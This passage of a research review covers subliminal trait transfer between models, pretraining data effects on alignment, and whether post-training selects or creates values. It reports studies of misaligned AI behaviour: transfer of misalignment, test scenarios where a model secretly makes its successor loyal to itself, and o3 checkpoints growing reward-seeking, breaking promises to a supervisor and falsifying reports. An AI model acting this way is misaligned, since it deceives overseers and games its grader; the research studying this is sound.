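The inner product of this step with *d* is positive if the student moves partly in the teacher's direction and negative if it moves partly the other way. It equals

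*d* · η*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η‖*Jd*‖²

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless *Jd* is zero, which would mean that the teacher's change didn't affect these outputs. This holds even if the outputs are unrelated to the trait. If the teacher acquired the trait in one small gradient step, *d* is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so the student's step strengthens it too.

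A student with different starting weights has its own Jacobian, *K*, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's by *g* before the teacher learns the trait. Its first step is η*K*ᵀ(*g* + *Jd*). The inner product of this step with *d* is η(*Kd*) · (*g* + *Jd*), which can be positive or negative. If the networks have different numbers of parameters, the inner product is undefined.

In a network with two weights and one output, the sign of a weight's update can depend on where the student starts. Suppose the teacher's output rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second. The teacher's trait comes from raising the first weight by 1, which raises the output by 2. A student with the same start, trained to match that rise, takes a step proportional to (4, 2), which also raises its first weight. In a student with a different start, the output might fall by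 1 for each unit of the first weight and rise by 1 for each unit of the second. Training it to match the same rise gives a step proportional to (−2, 2), which lowers its first weight. The first weight may also have nothing to do with the trait in that student.

Even for a shared start, the guarantee covers only one small step of plain gradient descent on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas real students take many steps and usually see only sampled text. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps could lose the alignment. The guaranteed movement can also be tiny. Zhang and Chen trained image classifiers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students with the same starting weights to match only the classifiers' outputs for handwritten digits. In one common type of network, practically none of the confusion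 passed to the student.

Strictly, the argument doesn't cover the owl experiment, because the teacher's preference there comes from a prompt, so its weights haven't changed and *d* is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. They argue that transfer fails between models because different models represent the same concept by different vectors. When they added OLMo's own vectors for a set of traits to its activations, OLMo became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits.

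### Do unrelated models pick up anything?

Li and colleagues trained small digit-recognition networks to match only some extra outputs of a teacher network, on random noise. Students that began from the teacher's initial weights then recognised 75.2% of handwritten digits, while those with other initial weights recognised 9.5%, which is about chance. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) dispute that the weights need to match closely. In their experiments with the same kind of task, transfer depended on whether the networks' final layers were compatible.

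*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a skill, counting letters, could pass between language models. A Qwen student trained on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions gained 16.8 percentage points. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. But the Nemotron model was much worse at the task to begin with, so it may have been less able to learn it from any teacher.

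The same doubt applies to preferences. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 at all, so if a Llama student fails to pick up a preference from numbers generated by Qwen, the difference in origin may not be the reason. A fair test also needs a student from each family trained on the output of a teacher from the same family.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and varied what the teacher's and student's base models had in common. In the table, "initial weights" means the random weights before pretraining. The second column is the share of students that favoured the animal more than any control student did, and the third is the median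 gain in the animal's probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| **Same Pythia model** | 97% | 35.3 points |
| **Pythia, same initial weights, different data order** | 47% | 6.0 points |
| **Pythia, different initial weights and data order** | 19% | 0.8 points |
| **Same OLMo model** | 86% | 9.6 points |
| **OLMo, same initial weights, different pretraining text** | 37% | 2.1 points |
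| **OLMo, different initial weights, same pretraining text** | 48% | 3.4 points |
| **One Pythia, one OLMo** | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer is above chance in every row, so a shared origin isn't necessary, though it makes a large difference. The second row shows that sharing initial weights is not enough for strong transfer. This fits the derivation, which requires identical weights when fine-tuning begins. By then, pretraining on differently ordered data has given the two models different weights.

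Part of the signal is how often the teacher writes each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only these frequencies. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as they did from the original numbers, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36% as much.

Traits transfer more easily between model families when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from sampled text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different base models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. But these probabilities include those for animal names, so the signal is less hidden. In a related test, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one once Tang and colleagues removed the animal names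 from the training loss.

Ordinary prose can also carry a preference between model families. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions while prompted to favour, for example, the United Kingdom, and a filter removes answers that refer to the country. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work that attributes the cross-family transfer to subtle traces of the preference left in the text. If those traces are the cause, the transfer is an ordinary effect of the training data.

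### Does it matter who wrote the text or who scored it?

Askin and colleagues separated these two roles in the second half of their study, which covers subliminal transfer of misalignment. They used models already fine-tuned on harmful answers as teachers. Each student started from the same aligned model as its teacher and trained on harmless requests. Llama students trained by supervised fine-tuning on their teachers' answers, after a filter had removed the bad ones, gave misaligned answers 29.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for their teachers. The students' rate was 41.2% when they wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored each word.

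They then kept the teacher fixed and changed the model that wrote the text. These are the students' rates of misaligned answers:

| Writer of the text | Qwen teacher and student | Llama teacher and student |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen** | 62.4% | 58.0% |
| **OLMo** | 59.9% | 57.5% |
| **Llama** | 58.9% | 60.4% |

Students learned most from text written by models in their own family, but the advantage was only two to four points. The teacher's probabilities had a much larger effect. Even on the reference solutions to mathematics problems, they raised a Llama student's rate from the original model's 6.7% to 21.8%.

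The writer could still matter in supervised fine-tuning, where the student sees no probabilities and learns from the teacher only through the text. Every student also shared its teacher's starting model, so the experiment can't show how much misalignment an unrelated student would have acquired.

### How kinship can distort a crossed design

Suppose that two starting models, A and B, both score 50 for honesty, and that a dataset changes a model's score only if a relative of that model wrote it. An honest relative adds 20 points and a dishonest one subtracts 20. With these invented scores, the analysis of variance gives a different answer depending on who wrote the datasets:

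| Writers of datasets 1 and 2 | A's scores | B's scores | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest relatives of A wrote both** | 70, 70 | 50, 50 | Base effect only |
| **Honest relative of A; a person** | 70, 50 | 50, 50 | Base, data and interaction, a third each |
| **Honest relative of A; honest relative of B** | 70, 50 | 50, 70 | Interaction only |
| **Honest relative of A; dishonest relative of B** | 70, 50 | 50, 30 | Base and data, half each |

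The last row is the most likely to mislead a researcher, because it shows no interaction that might signal a problem. It may also be the most realistic, because Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models lean towards different values. If each family's chatbots share the leanings of its reward models, fine-tuning on their text could strengthen those leanings in a model from the same family.

Most of the crossed experiments on instruction data avoid the problem, at least in its strong form, because their data came from OpenAI's models, which don't share weights with the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models trained on that data. Liu and colleagues' experiment on 66 values is more vulnerable to it because its data came from a Qwen model, but they found a close match between Qwen and OLMo, which suggests that the relation between the Qwen models didn't distort the comparison much.

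The simplest remedy is to use data written by people, but the researcher still has to check who selected the examples. In logit-linear selection, a model compares the two answers in each existing preference pair, with and without a system prompt that describes a trait. The researcher keeps the pairs for which the prompt most increases the model's preference for the better answer. Training on these pairs strengthens the trait, although the model wrote none of the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the method also works on different student models, so in a crossed experiment the trait would appear at least partly as a data effect.

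Data from an unrelated language model are cheaper, but showing that a model is unrelated can be hard, because developers often train on other models' output without listing all of it. Paraphrasing a related model's text is not a safe substitute. Askin and colleagues cite two studies in which traits passed through paraphrased data.

A third option is to have every family write a dataset and to train every family on all of them. Kinship then appears as a larger effect when the writer and student belong to the same family. With only two families, a kinship effect could still go unnoticed, as the last row of the table shows. Adding a dataset by an unrelated writer would reveal the effect, because A and B would both score 50 on that dataset. Each writer should also produce a control dataset without the trait, so the researcher can subtract the effect of imitating that writer's style.

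The analysis has to allow for models differing in how well they pass on traits and how well they pick them up. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with next-word probabilities, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to larger ones but learned little from them. In their experiments with numbers, which paired checkpoints from different points in one model's pretraining, the product of a teacher factor and a student factor, corrected for how close the checkpoints were, accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in Pythia. On a logarithmic scale the two factors would add, like a data effect and a base effect, and the correction for closeness would be the interaction.

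## What changes when pretraining is varied and post-training held fixed?

Changing only the pretraining text can change a model's choices even after identical post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained a 6.9-billion-parameter model several times, sometimes adding documents about AI systems that behave well. After the same post-training, a model given these documents throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions on 13% of test questions, compared with 35% for a model pretrained without them. How much of such a difference remains depends on the post-training and on how closely the test resembles the added documents.

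### What the label "base model" covers

Comparing Llama with Qwen can't isolate the effect of pretraining text, because the models also differ in architecture, size, tokeniser, initial random weights and amount of training (about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5). Any of these could contribute to a difference between the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on more datasets or with more seeds wouldn't separate the causes, because the base models would still differ in all these ways.

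Base models also differ in how much of their pretraining text looks like post-training data. Midtraining, the last phase of pretraining, uses more selective text, which can include questions with answers. Tice and colleagues, for example, put 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into midtraining so that their base models could handle the format of the test. If Llama and Qwen still differ after the same post-training, the difference may come from this kind of material rather than from the opinions in ordinary web pages.

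The cleaner experiment is to pretrain one model design on different text and keep everything else the same, but Itzhak and colleagues found this too expensive. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from start to finish, which a research group can afford, but not for many repeats.

### An early experiment with human preferences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried a small version of this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models with 124 million parameters. In their most successful method, a classifier scored each sentence of the pretraining text, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learned from offensive sentences, but it rarely wrote them when its text began with the "good" marker. The average toxicity of its writing, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0011, compared with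 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

Other models began with ordinary pretraining and saw the markers only in the last half or the last tenth of the text. These models always did worse than the ones that had markers from the start. But a later start also meant fewer marked sentences, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The models also had no common post-training afterwards, so we don't know whether the advantage of starting early would have survived it.

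### Adding good and bad examples of AI

Tice and colleagues asked whether models learn how to behave from what people write about AI. Science fiction, news and safety research often describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model told that it is an AI might therefore predict that it will behave the same way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For the filtered version, the researchers removed documents containing terms from a long blocklist, 9.3% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. For the remaining versions, they kept the web text and added synthetic documents, such as research papers, news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

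The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either follow the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

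Every version then had the same post-training of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the questions with matching documents. The last column shows the results with a system prompt identifying the model as an AI assistant, a setup closer to how the researchers questioned the base models.

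| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| **Filtered** | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| **Good examples throughout** | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| **Good examples in midtraining only** | 6.0% | 24.2% | 20.2% |
| **Good examples in a final 1%** | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% |
| **Bad examples throughout** | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% |
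| **Bad examples in midtraining only** | 67.2% | 44.6% | 46.8% |
| **Bad examples in a final 1%** | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% |

The base model that saw good examples throughout pretraining scored 35.5 points below the one pretrained on ordinary text. After post-training, the gap was 21.7 points without the prompt and 28.6 with it, or about three fifths and four fifths of the original gap. The textbook questions gave similar results, so the models hadn't just memorised answers to particular scenarios.

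The safety examples in post-training mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why misaligned choices became slightly more common after post-training in the models pretrained with good examples. Post-training aimed at the same behaviour as the test might have left a smaller gap between the differently pretrained models.

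When the bad examples came late, the model remained worse than the ordinary one after post-training, but when they ran throughout pretraining, it ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, the models' ranking before post-training doesn't reliably predict their ranking after it.

Chance could also have affected the results, because the researchers could afford only one pretraining run per version. Their error bars cover variation across eight ways of presenting each question, but not differences between runs. The ordinary base model's score of 45% also needs careful interpretation, since guessing would score 50%. This model favoured one answer position most strongly, and because every question appeared in both orders, that bias pulls its score towards 50%. Some of its apparent misalignment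 may therefore be a lack of any consistent preference.

### How far does the effect reach?

In online discussion of an early version of the study, readers suspected that the documents worked mainly because they resembled the test. Other results from the same experiments support this. Adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, helped much less. The documents about high-stakes choices also made little difference to general personality traits such as agreeableness. The textbook questions had no matching documents, but they posed the same kind of dilemma in the same two-option format.

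Adding good examples only in the final 1% of pretraining, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, left the post-trained model at 15.2%, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. This is partial evidence that the documents' content matters more than an early start, at least for good examples.

Another objection was that the filter removes most of what a model could learn about why an AI's action is good or bad. A model without that knowledge might start out better behaved but draw worse lessons if later training rewarded bad behaviour. One reader doubted the whole approach, arguing that a capable AI would have reason to seek power whatever it had learned about other AIs, because power helps with almost any goal. Good examples might then hide the early signs of misalignment without preventing it. Testing a small model on two-option questions can't settle whether this reader is right.

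Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the models on the bad medical, financial and sports advice from earlier experiments, and all four became misaligned on unrelated questions every time. The rates of misalignment varied, but no version of the pretraining text led to consistently lower rates. The models shared an architecture and post-training and differed only in their earlier training text, so this comes close to the missing test for emergent misalignment. The result suggests that what a model learns about AI in pretraining doesn't explain why some models are more susceptible than others, though other parts of the pretraining text still might.

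OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents with different post-training. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones. A third copy was trained on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

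On the original two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as trying to solve impossible coding tasks without cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any documents about misalignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to the model and so help it learn better behaviour later.

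This seriously limits the first result but does not directly refute it, because OpenAI used a different model and much less synthetic text, which it added only after ordinary pretraining. Geodesic Research, which produced *Alignment Pretraining*, now also says that the method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under the post-training that companies use for their products.

### Differences that appear only after more training

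Pretraining can teach a model something useful that tests don't detect until fine-tuning teaches the model the task. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from successive points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining, but later checkpoints did better than earlier ones after the same fine-tuning.

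Pretraining can also leave differences that post-training hides. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied how the text dealt with harmful subjects. They rewrote some harmful passages to explain the context and dangers. They turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into short educational texts about why the request is wrong.

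Before post-training, the ordinary base model completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After nearly identical post-training with safety examples, both complied with almost none. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that post-training had erased the difference. But Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and the ordinary model again complied with many harmful requests. These are the rates after the mathematics training, for different pretraining text:

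| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | 38.8% |
| **Only the safest text** | 43.8% |
| **Safest text and rewritten passages** | 33.6% |
| **The same, with refusals** | 25.1% |
| **The same, with moral education** | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text from the pretraining data made the model less safe, perhaps because it had no examples to teach it what a harmful request looks like. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, filtering reduced misaligned choices. The two filters removed different material and the tests measured different behaviour, so neither result refutes the other.

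The rewritten passages produced the largest single improvement, but more than half of the total came from refusals and moral lessons, which closely resemble what developers teach in post-training. The experiment therefore shows that such lessons last better when the model also encounters them in pretraining. It provides less evidence that ordinary human writing determines a model's values.

It isn't settled whether pretraining differences return after further training. The early version of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that models drifted back towards their base rates of misalignment after extra training on multiple-choice and Python questions. The revised version used about six times as much of this training and found no such drift.

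### The same fine-tuning can teach different values

Midtraining can also change what a model learns from its fine-tuning data. Li, Wichers and colleagues showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), using two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model and a dataset of opinions about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Such opinions could reflect a preference for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses.

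Two copies of a model were fine-tuned on the same data about cheese preferences, after first training on different documents. One copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's explained them by American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the cheese data. The result held on average over four seeds, so chance in a single run is unlikely to explain it.

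The effect of the cheese data depends on what the model learned before, which would appear as an interaction in a crossed design. This also suggests that earlier training can matter most when the fine-tuning data are ambiguous, as with preference data that contain little about freedom or love.

More fine-tuning can close the gap. Li and colleagues also taught two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models not to harm people as a way to avoid being replaced, with and without midtraining on documents about the principles involved. Midtraining reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed by a factor of 10 to 60. But one of the models did about as well without midtraining when it was fine-tuned on up to 80,000 examples that included written-out reasoning. The reward models trained on different amounts of preference data followed a similar pattern.

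### Why the same data may work better earlier

Work on specialist knowledge suggests why data can have a more lasting effect in pretraining. Researchers took 300 million tokens each of chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. Such data is usually saved for fine-tuning, but they also mixed it into the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model, at up to 5% of the text. They then fine-tuned this model and an ordinarily pretrained one on the same specialist data until further training stopped helping.

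The model with early exposure had a 0.8% to 2.0% lower loss on new specialist text in all three fields and lost less of its general knowledge. For music, it matched the ordinary model's best result with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens, and for proofs it beat an ordinary model three times its size. Extra passes over the data during fine-tuning couldn't have given the ordinary model the same benefit, because it had already been trained until it stopped improving.

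The difference seems to come from overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning what they have in common. Fine-tuning on a small dataset soon causes overfitting. Mixing the specialist examples with a large amount of general text during pretraining prevents it, even when each example appears more than thirty times.

Maini and colleagues found a similar contrast when they marked harmful text with a warning tag and used the tag to steer the model away from writing such text. After the mathematics training, the model answered about 8% of harmful requests if the tags were in pretraining and about 30% if they were only in fine-tuning. However, the tags covered far more text in pretraining, so the amount of tagged text may explain the difference as much as the timing does.

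Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, introduced the same safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, with only safe text before that point. With ordinary sampling, the post-trained models were safest when the data started partway through, even though they were then trained on less of it. When the researchers used the warning tags to steer the model, starting at the beginning worked best.

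### Post-training with no pretraining at all

The most extreme way to vary pretraining is to leave it out. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, trained models with the Qwen2.5 architecture from random weights, using only supervised fine-tuning data. Apart from the architecture, the models kept only Qwen's tokeniser, which carries a little information about which pieces of text are common.

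The coding models trained on about 2.6 million programming questions with worked solutions, and separate models trained on 3.2 million mathematics questions. Each model processed about 100 billion tokens, far more than most fine-tuning experiments use. For comparison, the researchers gave the same fine-tuning to Qwen's own base models, and to models pretrained on only 10 billion tokens of web text, less than a thousandth of the usual amount. These are the scores on LiveCodeBench V5, a set of competitive programming problems:

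| Model size | Qwen base model without fine-tuning | No pretraining | Less than 0.1% of pretraining | Full pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 billion** | 0.8% | 35.0% | 29.7% | 49.2% |
| **3 billion** | 4.0% | 41.5% | 41.6% | 55.6% |
| **7 billion** | 10.1% | 44.4% | 52.3% | 58.7% |
| **14 billion** | 5.8% | 51.0% | 53.9% | 60.3% |

The largest model with no pretraining solved 51% of the problems, only 9 percentage points fewer than the fully pretrained one. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model on the small amount of web text closed more than half of the gap. Heavy post-training can therefore teach a difficult skill almost from scratch, not just bring out what the model already knew.

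This experiment does not show that post-training could do the same for values. The coding test closely resembled the training data, although the datasets' creators had removed overlapping problems. When Hassid and colleagues tested the mathematics models on code and the coding models on mathematics, the models did poorly, with or without pretraining. A value such as honesty has to apply in situations the training examples never covered, and the experiment found no sign of generalisation that broad.

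Competitive programming also requires little knowledge of the world, as Hassid and colleagues point out. Being kind to a friend who has baked a terrible cake requires knowing what friends expect and what hurts them. Novels, letters and forum posts are full of this knowledge, but programming solutions rarely include it. A model trained without such text might learn to produce kind phrases in familiar cases but fail in unfamiliar ones.

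Models with similar scores can also have different dispositions. Two models that solve the same problem have both found a correct program, but most questions about values have no single correct answer that training would push every model towards. The worked solutions also came from other language models that had been pretrained, so even the models with no pretraining learned indirectly from its results, along with any values that showed in the text.

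## Does post-training select values already learned or create new ones?

Some researchers think the base model has already learned to write as people and characters with many different values, and that post-training selects one of them to answer the user. Others think that enough training, especially reinforcement learning, builds dispositions the base model lacked. The two accounts predict different results for a crossed design, but most experiments so far fit both. The best evidence that a disposition can grow during post-training comes from a single reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, and even that run doesn't show that the disposition was new.

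### The case for selection

To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a model needs some representation of what the speaker believes and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining therefore produces something like an author who can write many characters. A conversation with a chatbot is a text with two speakers, the user and the Assistant, and post-training refines the Assistant's character. Each training example is evidence about that character, because some people are more likely than others to give the answer it contains.

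The strictest version of this idea treats fine-tuning as an update of beliefs. For any two characters,

odds after training = odds before × (probability that the first would give the training answers / probability that the second would)

This view accounts for emergent misalignment and for why it doesn't appear when the user asks for the insecure code. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is too strong for the evidence, but find the general idea useful.

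Some of their evidence is hard to explain unless post-training selects values the model has already learned. When they gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought about its "secret goal", it continued with making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that. They also cite work on GPT-4o, which found an internal feature that controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. But they warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to find and interpret than new ones, which would bias such evidence towards selection.

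The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed an older version of this view, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it a format for talking to users, so a small set of examples should be enough. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training, agrees that it mainly draws out what the base model can already do, but not that the result is superficial. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, for example, can raise a base model's scores on a range of reasoning tests. He compares the base model to a racing car's chassis and engine, and post-training to the aerodynamic changes that make the car much faster during a season. He grants that post-training can also teach new skills, and that it is hard to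 tell when a skill is entirely new.

Telling selection from creation is harder still for values than for skills. A base model that can't solve a problem lacks the skill, at least in that format. But a base model can write a cruel or a kind speech on request, so in a weak sense it has already learned nearly every value that people write about.

### The case for creation

Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without any pre-training. As Marks and colleagues acknowledge, networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without training on human games. They expect the case that post-training selects values already learned to weaken as developers scale up post-training, although they noticed no weakening during 2025.

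*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* notes that strong reinforcement learning can make the reasoning a model writes before answering less readable and a less faithful record of how it reached its answer. If training only chose among human-like characters, this reasoning should stay human-like. The essay allows that weak reinforcement learning may still look like selection.

Neither argument is directly about values. The most informative experiment on values concerns reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever earns a high score from the grader, which is the program or model that scores answers in training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for high scores and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

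In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader to measure how much it sought reward. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and the users prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences swapped. The more both copies followed the grader's preferences rather than the users', the more reward-seeking the original model was.

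They applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run aimed to improve abilities and included no safety training. The documents described preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set two of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) against each other. Combining three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions gave 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. This is a crossed design whose starting models are four stages of one model's training.

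On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law, so they weren't just more responsive to any authority in the documents.

Højmark and colleagues then compared the earliest and latest checkpoints on honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. The test made the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then gave it a coding task that it could complete by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, and the last column compares the odds under the beliefs from the two sets of documents.

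| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early checkpoint** | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| **Late checkpoint** | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise more often than the early one under the first belief and less often under the second. Rescaling the outcome could not remove this interaction. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

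This evidence comes from one run of one model, and on two of the four main coding tests the rise was small and mixed. Later checkpoints might also have absorbed the documents better, though Højmark and colleagues found that this didn't adequately explain the change. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on OLMo 3 with checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. That was a small project for a training course, but its result agrees with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning changed OLMo 3's values less than any other stage did.

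All four o3 checkpoints came from the same base model, so the growth in reward-seeking must have happened in post-training. But this doesn't show that reinforcement learning created the disposition. Pretraining text contains plenty of students who write what the examiner wants to read, and reinforcement learning may have made the model more likely to act like them.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

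Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could use these measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, such as the argument in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

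An invented example shows why. Suppose that a model can succeed in each environment either by a shortcut that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. Each shortcut starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy. Every round of training takes place in one environment and doubles the weight of each strategy that works in it. This is the position after twelve rounds:

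| Environments | Rounds in each | Weight of general strategy | Weight of each shortcut | Odds of general strategy over shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 12 | 4,096 | 4,096,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| **4** | 3 | 4,096 | 8,000 | About 1 to 2 |
| **12** | 1 | 4,096 | 2,000 | About 2 to 1 |

Every row has the same amount of training, but only the general strategy benefits from all of it. *Physics of RL* reports a related result from a more detailed toy model, in which reward-seeking becomes dominant with enough variety, even when it starts out very rare.

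Strictly speaking, the training in this example selects a strategy the model already had, though one too rare for most tests to find, rather than creating a new one. Almost any result can be described this way, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small. The disagreement is testable only if "already learned" is defined more narrowly. A reasonable definition is that a prompt or a handful of examples can reliably bring the value out of the base model.

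### Rival predictions for a crossed design

If post-training selects, the same data can bring out different values in different base models. Suppose that bad medical advice fits a malicious adviser and a sarcastic one equally well and rules out a competent one, while good advice rules out the first two. From its pretraining text, model A has learned to expect nine sarcastic advisers for every malicious one, and model B the reverse. These are the probabilities that each model ends up writing as a malicious adviser:

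| | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | About 0% | 10% |
| **Model B** | About 0% | 90% |

The result depends on the combination of model and data. More of the same bad advice wouldn't make the two models' results converge, because it fits both remaining characters equally well. If neither model had learned to write malicious advisers, no amount of this data would produce one. The selection hypothesis therefore predicts that fine-tuning will produce only characters the base model has already learned to write.

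If post-training creates new values, the training itself determines the model's disposition. Two base models given more of the same training should then grow more alike until only seed variation separates them. If post-training instead selects among values already learned, and the data is ambiguous, a plot of the gap between the models against the amount of training should level off above the level expected from seed variation.

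The test works only if the data are ambiguous. If the data fit one character much better than the others, selection also predicts that the models will converge, since enough evidence outweighs any starting odds. If the advisers in the examples gloated over their patients' injuries, both A and B would end up malicious.

Reinforcement learning complicates the other prediction, because a model is rewarded only for strategies it tries. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes the result as "rich-get-richer". In the simplest algorithm, a successful strategy gains strength in proportion to how often the model uses it, so the more common of two equally good strategies pulls further ahead. Two base models that start out using different strategies most often could therefore become less alike under identical training, even if both acquired dispositions that neither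 had before.

Copies of the same model can diverge too. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained 60 copies of Qwen3.5-2B on questions about subjects such as its own feelings, and let each copy set the reward for its own answers. The copies ended up with different personas, including one that professed love for the universe, a Party loyalist and one that wrote hyphenated word salad. The first two could have come from a repertoire of characters the model had already learned, but the word salad is unlikely to have. This is an extreme case, because training has no fixed target when a model rewards itself, but a test for convergence under reinforcement learning would still need many seeds.

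### Findings that fit both accounts

Several of the main results from earlier experiments don't help to decide between the two accounts:

| Finding | If post-training selects | If post-training creates |
|---|---|---|
| **About 100,000 preference pairs offset the gap between Llama and Gemma reward models** | Enough evidence outweighed different starting odds | New training replaced the old leaning |
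| **Training on a value had similar side effects in OLMo and Qwen** | Both learned similar characters from similar text | The same data built the same dispositions |
| **Qwen stayed more informative than Llama after the same training** | The models had different repertoires | The training was too brief |

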